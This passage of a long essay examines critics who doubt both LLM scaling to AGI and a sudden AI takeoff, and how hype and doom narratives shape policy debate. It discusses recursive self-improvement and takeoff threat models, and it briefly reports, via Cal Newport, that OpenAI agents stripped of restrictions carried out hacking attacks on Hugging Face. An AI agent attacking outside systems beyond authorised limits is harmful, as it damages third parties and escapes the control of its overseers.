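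The fourth part has held up best. Yudkowsky points out that world output has grown exponentially for a very long time, which contradicts the claim that self-improving systems can't grow that way. But he broadly accepts that scientific progress has recently been linear, and blames dysfunctional institutions rather than any limit on minds. The two are partly using different measures, and as Lewis noted, no scale of ability has equal steps.

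Chollet and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much of the work would stay slow. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with no new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that AI would progress perhaps 50 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction u of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes k times faster, the whole goes 1/(u + (1 − u)/k) times faster. With k = 1,000, a gain of about 50 requires u to be roughly 2%. If u were 20%, the gain would be no more than fivefold, however clever the researchers were. Chollet in effect thinks that u is large, but neither his essay nor Yudkowsky's reply gives an estimate of it.

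Chollet had written that better brains would not qualitatively affect a loop that civilization has been running for ages. Salvaggio now reports some evidence from a real laboratory, METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with code, with substantial uncertainty. A doubling is hard to reconcile with a steady linear pace, but it is not yet an explosion, and someone who believes in bottlenecks could easily accept it.

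Chollet has a different reason for doubting language models. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning* he argued that neural networks generalize only to situations very close to their training data, while people can adapt to radically new ones. In 2019 he recast this as a distinction between skill, which is how well a system performs a task, and intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills from a little experience. A developer can give a system skill by training it on enough data. To measure intelligence, Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

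The claim about local generalization has held up poorly, since a proof that mathematicians had sought since the nineteenth century is hardly close to anything in the training data. His July 2017 forecast has held up better. He predicted that pure deep learning would be replaced by a blend of networks, for intuition, and formal programs, for reasoning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested such a blend on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. Its program has no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public set, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural entry, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which the paper reports is better than either achieved alone. Contest entries have to run on modest hardware, so the result is little evidence about the largest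 models.

The low price makes it harder to infer a gradual takeoff from this. If the missing ingredient turned out to be a symbolic program that needs little computing power, developers would already own far more than it required, and Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff in that situation. However, scoring 13 percent on a set of puzzles is very far from supplying that ingredient.

Chollet's remark that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" also suggests that he doesn't think AGI is far off. The remark makes sense only if a better route exists and the popularity of language models has drawn people away from it. It is some years old, though Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted it in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

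So his two doubts rest on different grounds and are slightly in tension. In his 2017 essay, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. On his website, he now lists developing algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction, which he equates with general intelligence, as one of his main interests. Once intelligence is defined as a measurable efficiency, it is also something an engineer could increase. If both doubts had come from a single premise about the nature of intelligence, this change should have weakened his objection to language models, but it seems to have sharpened it. His argument from bottlenecks doesn't depend on the old premise.

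Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, still rejects the idea of a general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article published in June, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Protein-folding programs, chess engines, translation software and chatbots are separate systems built for different purposes. In her view, calling them all AI creates the illusion of one thing that can learn to do anything. She also considers human intelligence ill-defined, and traces the idea that a single number can measure it to race science.

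Emily Bender's objection to language models rests on her account of how people understand language. Readers infer what a writer meant from the choice of words, what they think the writer knows and believes, and what they have in common with the writer, rather than extracting a meaning contained in the words. We do this automatically, so when a machine produces fluent text, we imagine a mind behind it. Bender's example is ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that people confided in even though it mostly turned their statements into questions. She holds that today's models are more complex but still only manipulate linguistic form. She coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" with Timnit Gebru and others in 2021 to describe this.

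This is a convincing explanation of why people overestimate chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether scaling can lead to AGI, because AGI is defined by what a system can do. A proof that passes a computer's check is correct even if the system that wrote it understood none of it. Bender's answer to ordinary test results is that researchers extrapolate from a finite set of questions and then mistake the modeling of word patterns for reasoning. That answer works for benchmarks but not for a new proof of an old conjecture. Her claim that every system serves a single purpose also fits chess engines far better than language models, since the same language model can translate, write software and do mathematics.

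Bender would probably reject the definition. She asks what counts as something people can do, and thinks most attempts to define AI by comparison with humans fail. To that extent, she is rejecting the question of whether scaling reaches AGI rather than answering no.

She gives no argument about how fast a takeoff would be, but her view suggests one: if "artificial intelligence" doesn't name any one thing, no single thing could take off. Salvaggio comes close to this argument by asking what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so designs a better one. At Anthropic, by contrast, the "self" that is improving faster is a company made up of staff, models and data centers.

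It is fair to ask what "self" is improving, but a takeoff doesn't need one. If AI made a company's research ten times faster, and then a hundred times, governments would have the same trouble keeping up whether or not anyone could identify what was improving. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to Chollet, who had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion think only of individual minds. Yudkowsky said it matters little whether one pictures a hundred agents or one, as long as they behave in a coherent, goal-directed way when seen from outside.

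If Bender did hold this argument, she could change her mind about language models and still keep it, because a chatbot that understood every word would still be a different thing from a chess engine. Her suspicion of "intelligence" as a single quantity would also support both doubts, which makes her the best candidate among these critics for the shared-premise explanation. But her readers have to draw the connection to doubt about a sudden takeoff themselves.

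### Limits that lie outside the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to deliberately keeping the two doubts separate. In a 2024 newsletter post about what they called scaling myths, they doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the following year, does not rely on that doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5 later disappointed many people and led some of them to the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new readers that they had probably misunderstood it. They wrote that the essay predicts slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall", but because the effects would be slow even if capabilities kept improving rapidly. Even a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to doubt this prediction.

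The "AI as normal technology" thesis doesn't depend on AI being weak. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of a company's big decisions to AI. The author wonders how anyone could call that normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a normal technology because it goes through a series of steps from invention to product to adoption. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives the example of law firms. After a developer builds a better research tool on a new language model, someone still has to persuade the firms to adopt it. A better model removes few of the limits on product development and adoption.

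Testing is one of the limits in dangerous work. AI Futures Project's critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes the essay's main example. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own trials. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures lead hospitals and regulators to demand long trials. Narayanan and Kapoor say the methods used in such fields are decades behind those available.

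Habit limits the use of AI in everyday work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference show that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The guide adds that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

That last figure shows that people can ignore a better tool that is one click away. But the guide also reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. One design change at one company removed a barrier that had lasted for most of a year. Other barriers, such as the rules for medical devices, are harder to remove, and the speed of change depends a good deal on how many barriers are of each kind. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects more generally that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at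 first, but that this is no reason to think AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

These arguments concern change in the world, so Narayanan and Kapoor need another reason to doubt a sudden rise in capability. Narayanan argues in the slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing, which can happen only as fast as people put it to work. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. If this were right, slow adoption would also slow improvement in the models, and a single limit would support both doubts.

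So far, the evidence goes against the prediction. The recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found at OpenAI was in pretraining, which relies on existing text. Models have also learned a great deal by doing, but mostly on programming and math tasks that a computer can grade without waiting for customers. The argument is still plausible for driving or nursing, where experience has to come from the real world.

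They also predict that AI will never do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think these tasks leave little room above good human performance. They set no date for this prediction, so it could never be fully confirmed, though one clear success for AI would refute it.

They say much less about recursive self-improvement, which surprised Alexander, who considers it the main point of dispute. In the guide, they argue that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence because an AI can't overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes "nowhere close" look wrong, though people still run the research there. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be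 wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they took the prospect of automated AI research seriously but still expected people and organizations to set the pace.

That footnote is unusual, because the rest of the essay presents its claims as interdependent. In a note to readers of the original, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two describe their aim as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They say that a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, predictions and possibly values, which reinforce one another and form "a tight bundle". According to the guide, this means that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027* risks inconsistency, and that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

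In practice, they seem to treat their doubts about takeoff and scaling as less dependent on each other than this would imply at face value. The guide says that the thesis doesn't depend on any slowdown in capability, which already separates the two doubts. It also says that the arguments about the economy and the arguments about safety hardly overlap, so a person could coherently accept one set and not the other. The two sets share a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

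So neither doubt implies the other, and people hold both because of how they read evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor observe this in the debate about the speed of adoption, where both camps look at the same figures and each becomes more certain. Someone who sees slow adoption everywhere will tend to treat a disappointing model as typical and an impressive one as a demonstration that few people will use. This way of reading evidence can sustain both doubts for years.

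Values also play a part. The guide says that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it. The "are" is a factual claim that evidence could overturn, while the "should be" is a policy that one might support even more strongly if the factual claim turned out to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor openly call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A reader judging whether a sudden takeoff is likely has to separate the prediction from the prescription, which the sentence "AI is normal technology" makes hard to do.

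### The five cases side by side

The last column gives the dates of the statements discussed above, but some of these critics may have held their views for longer.

| | Ground for doubting scaling | Ground for doubting a sudden takeoff | Would the second doubt survive without the first? | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marcus** | Networks reason unreliably and need symbols and a lasting memory | None given | Nothing to test | Scaling (2022) |
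| **LeCun** | Language models lack world models and can't plan | Says that progress will be gradual, with little argument | In part: the list of missing pieces would go, but the view that intelligence is specialized would remain | Scaling (2022), then takeoff (2024) |
| **Chollet** | Networks acquire skill from data but adapt poorly to what is new | Self-improving systems run into bottlenecks | Yes | Takeoff (2012), then deep learning (2017) |
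| **Bender** | Language models manipulate form without meaning | None given, though "AI names no one thing" suggests one | Yes, if she holds it | Language models (2021) |
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | Scaling alone won't be enough, and AI must now learn by doing | Testing, habits and institutions limit the speed of change | Yes for change in the world, less clearly for capability | Scaling (2024), then takeoff (2025) |

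## Why do critics treat hype and doom as one story?

Many critics treat hype and doom as one story because both depend on the claim that AI is, or soon will be, immensely powerful. A critic who rejects that claim can dismiss both at once. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team, make this case at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). Their argument covers a sudden takeoff along with the companies' other predictions.

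### The argument of *The AI Con*

The book opens at a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their p(doom), the probability that AI will kill us all, and for a matching p(hope). The estimates of doom ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think this was the wrong question.

1. Boosters, who expect AI to solve our problems, agree with doomers, who expect it to kill us, about what AI is. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast episode, Bender says both think that AI is one thing, that it is imminent and that it is inevitable. She calls this the same position "with just a different twist at the end".
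2. Boosters and doomers are both wrong about this. "AI" is a marketing term for a mixed set of technologies, and nothing much supports the idea that we are a step away from science fiction.
3. The false claim is profitable. It makes the builders look almost godlike and makes investors afraid of missing out. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies, nearly half of all they invested.
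4. It also draws attention away from people whom these products are already hurting. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his driver's license to footage of someone else. In 2023, Porcha Woodruff spent eleven hours in custody after a similar error, while eight months pregnant.
5. So lawmakers and the public should discard both stories and ask what exactly each product automates.

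Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Con* condenses the message to one sentence: the bots probably won't kill you, and they probably won't save you.

Most of this argument depends on whether AI really is weak, in which case both the hype and the doom stories fail. If AI isn't weak, the profits and the wrongful arrests are still good reasons to distrust the companies and worry about the present, but they don't show that either story is false. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing.

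### Criti-hype and TESCREAL

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described part of this pattern in a 2021 essay on "criti-hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes criti-hype as a kind of technological doom-mongering and adds that the people who warn of disaster are often selling something. If a company boasts that its app can make anyone buy anything, a critic who warns that the app will destroy free will has accepted the boast and helped to advertise the product.

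Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, describe a similar idea with the borrowed phrase "wishful worries". These are "problems that it would be nice to have", because only a spectacularly successful technology could cause them.

Vinsel also makes this complaint about his own profession. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote in 2024 that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology but study whatever is newest and most hyped, even though few people use it yet and it can't be doing much harm. So an AI ethics researcher can engage in criti-hype as easily as an AI-risk proponent. Bender and Hanna argue that the industry itself spreads the frightening story. Hanna told KQED that boosters and doomers are often the same people or move in the same circles. Vinsel interviewed Bender in New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender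 on AI Hype*.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced AI hype and doom to common roots. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute DAIR, summarizes the paper as arguing that the drive to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the people behind it speak of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Torres has also compared effective altruists, many of whom fear AI, with effective accelerationists, who want it developed as fast as possible, and found their visions of the future nearly identical.

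Unlike Bender and Hanna's argument, Gebru and Torres's doesn't depend on AI being weak, so a critic could agree with it and still expect scaling to succeed. If AGI is achievable, it matters even more who is building it and what they believe. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports another objection that doesn't depend on AI being weak, which is that engineers can't make a system safe if nobody has defined what it is.

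The label has had a mixed reception. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and asks whether grouping them under one name is informative. If a set of beliefs is suspicious because people in one social circle hold it, the critics' own pair of doubts is suspicious for the same reason.

### Why denying both is the simplest message

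A critic might have ten minutes with a senator to discuss facial recognition. If she grants that scaling will probably work, she concedes the boosters' main premise, and the senator may conclude that the investors are right and the country should not fall behind. If she grants that a sudden takeoff is possible, she concedes the doomers' premise, and it becomes reasonable to ask about p(doom). Either way, she will spend much of her time explaining why the facial recognition arrests in Detroit should still come first.

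Conceding a small chance of a sudden takeoff weakens a critic's position more than conceding a small chance that scaling will work. She could give scaling a 20% chance and still call the companies' promises reckless. But people usually measure a risk by multiplying the loss by its probability, as Bareis and colleagues note. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, far more than any other harm she warns about. She can avoid this comparison by denying the danger or by refusing to put a number on it. Bender and Hanna do the latter, calling p(doom) estimates fantasy. They have a point, since nobody has a record of past extinctions from which to calculate the rate, but that doesn't mean the probability is close to zero.

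If she denies both, none of this comes up. Her denial is consistent and fits in a sentence, and nobody can quote it in support of either camp. This would encourage critics to hold the two doubts together even if neither doubt supported the other. It would also encourage audiences to hear them together, as many did when they mistook Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change for a forecast of weak AI.

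We can only guess how much this pressure affects what critics believe, as opposed to what they emphasize. None of them describes adopting a view because it was easier to defend. The pressure can't explain the origin of Chollet's doubts about takeoff, because they predate any public campaign against AI hype.

### Does a shared premise make it one story?

The argument that AI boosters and doomers tell the same story is only as strong as the evidence that AI is weak. A drug company and a patients' group may both believe a new pill is very potent, but the company says it cures people and the group says it kills them. If the pill does nothing, both are wrong. If it is potent, it matters a great deal which of them is right, and it would be odd to dismiss them together. The evidence that AI is weak has got worse since Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024. Language models now prove theorems,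 for example.

Many doomers also reject part of the premise they supposedly share, since people who campaign to stop the development of AGI must think it can be stopped. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the book, quotes Bender and Hanna's claim that alignment research, or work on making AI do what people intend, presupposes that AI is inevitable. The review seems right to reply that a government can prepare for bioweapons without thinking that someone is bound to build them.

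The two camps want different policies as well. Another review, netwars' *The AI Con* (2025), says the boosters in the book complain about regulation while the doomers promote AI safety. Treating them as one group can lead to mistakes. Bareis and colleagues, for example, say that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the center of US policy. But Andreessen, whom they also call an accelerationist, is one of the best-known opponents of that agenda.

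### Who gains from which claim?

A vaccine maker profits from saying that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may well work. Likewise, a company that profits from calling its AI powerful may well be right. A belief's usefulness may be a reason to doubt it, but usefulness alone can't show that the belief is false.

The critics' strong reply is that pointing out a source's interests is ordinary scrutiny. Medical journals require researchers to disclose who paid for a trial, and a jury may hear what an expert witness charged. AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own models. If a company would call its product world-changing whether or not it was, its announcement is almost no evidence that it is. That is a good reason to ignore advertising, but not to believe the opposite. The reply also works poorly against the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who said he was leaving Google largely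 so that he could criticize the technology freely.

The same scrutiny applies to skeptics. From the 1950s, cigarette makers fought regulation by spreading doubt that smoking causes cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did much the same with climate change. AI companies could likewise defend their profits by calling superintelligence a fantasy. A critical report in 1973 led Britain to slash its funding for AI, and academics who remember such a collapse might play down grand predictions for fear of causing another. Such possible motives don't show that any particular skeptic is insincere.

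Meta has already used an argument very like the critics'. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments against worrying about extinction, including one from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention and that many predictions about its future abilities are speculative. Gebru, who has long opposed companies like Meta, says similar things.

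It is also unclear whether fear is good for business. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that an AI company that frightened people on purpose would be inviting regulation. Extinction talk may still attract investors, who care about how powerful a product is, even if it also invites regulation.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

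The distraction claim has had prominent supporters. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, according to a reply in *Big bang, low bar*. Bender and Hanna say that people worried about humanity's future should work to decarbonize the economy. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they complain of a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy.

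In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

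The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change compared with the control group. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

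| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

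Six of the seven changes are increases. The one decrease is the largest change on the ten-point scale, but it narrowly misses the 0.05 threshold for significance, so the paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Responses to the same question in the third study showed no fall. The unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall is probably small. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

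So a few alarming headlines probably don't make people care less about bias or misinformation, though years of them might have a different effect. A bigger limitation is that people can rate both dangers highly, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislature has only so many days in session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the questions of funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulatory attention.

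The evidence on institutions is much thinner, and people read the same events in opposite ways. Bareis and colleagues cite California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for AI models and made large companies legally liable, as a sign that talk of existential risk has begun to shape policy. Swoboda and colleagues cite the governor's veto of the bill as a sign that such talk hasn't taken over. The same governor signed several laws against deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so the critics' advice about interests applies here too.

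Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. They also note that organizations working on AI ethics kept their funding. Neither side can say how much those organizations would have received, or which laws would have passed, if nobody had talked about extinction, so the claim that such talk distracted institutions remains plausible but untested. Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer might clean training data to remove bias and do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

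### Critics who keep only part of the message

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, holds both doubts but rejects the idea that the companies are putting on an act. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he responds to Anthropic employees who publicly said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that scaling language models won't be nearly enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid technical details. He dismisses self-improvement a little too quickly, given METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

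Newport thinks the employees mean what they say, and he sees their sincerity as the problem because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is an incident in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's experiments with AI agents led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions from the agents because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. He admits that OpenAI's interest in going public may also have been a motive, but he says that the more he talks to people connected to these companies, the more he attributes their recklessness to sincere belief. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly told Congress in 2024 that outsiders often take AGI for science fiction or marketing,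 while the companies' engineers pursue it in earnest.

If Newport is right, belief in superintelligence is already causing harm, and critics who want to prevent that harm should pay close attention to the belief. Newport also responded to the employees' warning by calling for intervention against the companies, so if the warning was meant as advertising, it didn't work on him.

Other critics also oppose the companies but question the emphasis on hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss AI as a con or doomerism as advertising. They point to people who lost visas because an AI tool flagged something they had said, and to a jobs crisis they believe is under way. Some of these harms would get worse if the technology improved. A facial recognition system that never made a mistake would not have sent the police to Robert Williams's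 house, but a government could use it to find anyone who had attended a protest. Someone who fears that can oppose the companies just as firmly while expecting scaling to work.

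## Who sides with whom in public arguments about AI?

People who doubt a sudden takeoff are on several sides of the public argument about AI. AI ethics researchers and their supporters have cited this doubt to argue for regulating companies now, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has cited it to argue that AI needs little regulation. Scaling skeptics also disagree with each other. In 2023, Marcus signed an open letter with AI-risk proponents, and Bender condemned the letter.

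### The parrots paper and the pause letter

In late 2020, Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the ethical problems of large language models. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team at the time. Paul reports in *Thousands of Google Employees Back Fired AI Researcher in Open Letter* that Gebru was asked to retract the paper and said she would resign unless Google explained the request. Gebru says Google then fired her. Google said she had ignored its requirements for submitting papers and threatened to resign (Boing Boing, 2020).

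Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that within days of Google dismissing Gebru, more than 1,400 people had signed a letter supporting her, nearly 600 of them Google employees. Google dismissed Mitchell too. In May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned both dismissals and questioned whether to keep taking Google's sponsorship. Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, and Hanna left Google to join it. The Tech Workers Coalition (2022) published Hanna's resignation letter.

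These researchers therefore had strong personal reasons to distrust AI companies. But the quarrel with Google can't be why they doubted language models, because it began over a paper that already expressed those doubts.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first citation, supporting the claim that AI poses profound risks, is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

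The four researchers who wrote the paper objected to being cited this way. Fortune (2023) reported that Bender said the letter fed the hype about AI. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it treated questionable ideas as given and that its priorities suited the institute's supporters. On 31 March, all four published a reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but finding them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes their demands that companies be required to disclose their training data and model designs, and that they answer for what their models produce.

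The pause letter and the parrots authors' response overlap more than their tone suggests. The letter also asks for audits, new regulators and liability for harm. They differ mainly on the pause itself and on whether "powerful digital minds" are worth discussing. Kapoor and Narayanan took a position close to the parrots authors' in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on labor were real risks but thought the letter had misdescribed them.

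Marcus and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, according to a report in The Verge quoted by Joe.My.God. LeCun's name was also on the list for a while, but the signature was fake.

A signature on the letter is poor evidence of what the signer believes. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the early signers and heard back from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The people who replied may not be typical, but their answers show that Marcus could join AI-risk proponents in asking for a pause without sharing those proponents' expectations about takeoff.

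### May 2023

Soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May, CNN asked him about Gebru, and he said her concerns were not as "existential" as his. Free Press published a coalition letter in reply. Its signers, including Gebru and the scholar Safiya Noble, rejected the idea that wealthy white men should decide what counts as an existential threat. They complained that technology executives and their publicists had defined the risks for too long, while other communities suffered the harms.

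On 30 May, a one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics who already saw AI hype and AI doom as parts of the same story took the signatures of two leading laboratory heads as confirmation. Bender and Hanna responded in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not an imagined extinction.

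In their essay *AI Risks* that October, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted the participants into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The warriors talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders mostly side with the reformers. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks against the doomsayers, because he says the dangers of AI will not be sudden and will leave us time to change course. They use this doubt about a sudden takeoff as part of a case for more regulation, concluding that lawmakers can turn to racist policing and corporate power now without neglecting a catastrophe.

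### Takeoff skeptics who want less regulation

LeCun reaches a different conclusion from a similar doubt. He wants developers to publish their models for anyone to download and modify, and he has argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research. Views about takeoff matter here because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If AI improves gradually, people can find out what a published model does and prepare for the next one, but if a model could set off a sudden takeoff, publishing it might be a mistake that nobody has time to correct. LeCun's doubt also suited Meta, his employer until recently, whose strategy was to publish open models.

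Sacks connected takeoff to policy most directly. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identifies him as the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post. He said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were beginning to specialize.

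Sacks called AGI overhyped, but he praised the strong improvement in the models and said the situation could change. He was pleased that five American companies were competing, wanted more open models, and thought the most likely dystopia was a government using AI companies to censor and control people. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution, endorsed Sacks's post and was also happy with GPT-5.

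The post is fair evidence against the view that one laboratory would pull away with models like those of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do most AI research, because the same lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose one company is twelve weeks ahead of its rival, and each company's effective compute doubles every year. The leader then has 2^(12/52), or about 1.2 times, as much as its rival. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would give it 2^6, or 64 times, as much. So someone who expects a sudden takeoff should also predict a close race beforehand.

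Three months later, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires that he said had spent $1 billion to manufacture that distrust. Gebru and Torres have also traced fear of AI to effective altruism and its donors, but they want to restrain the AI companies. By January 2026, Sacks was equating calls for stronger safety rules with giving up the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). Bender and Sacks both reject the doom narrative, but they agree on almost no questions of legislation.

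### Is the left ignoring AI?

In February 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, that much of the intellectual left had come to see AI as glorified autocomplete. He quotes examples from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and traces them to Bender and the parrots paper, which has about 8,000 citations. He says Bender's claim is a philosophical one about meaning, which no improvement in the models could refute. Readers who pick it up third-hand mistake it for a measurement of what the models can do.

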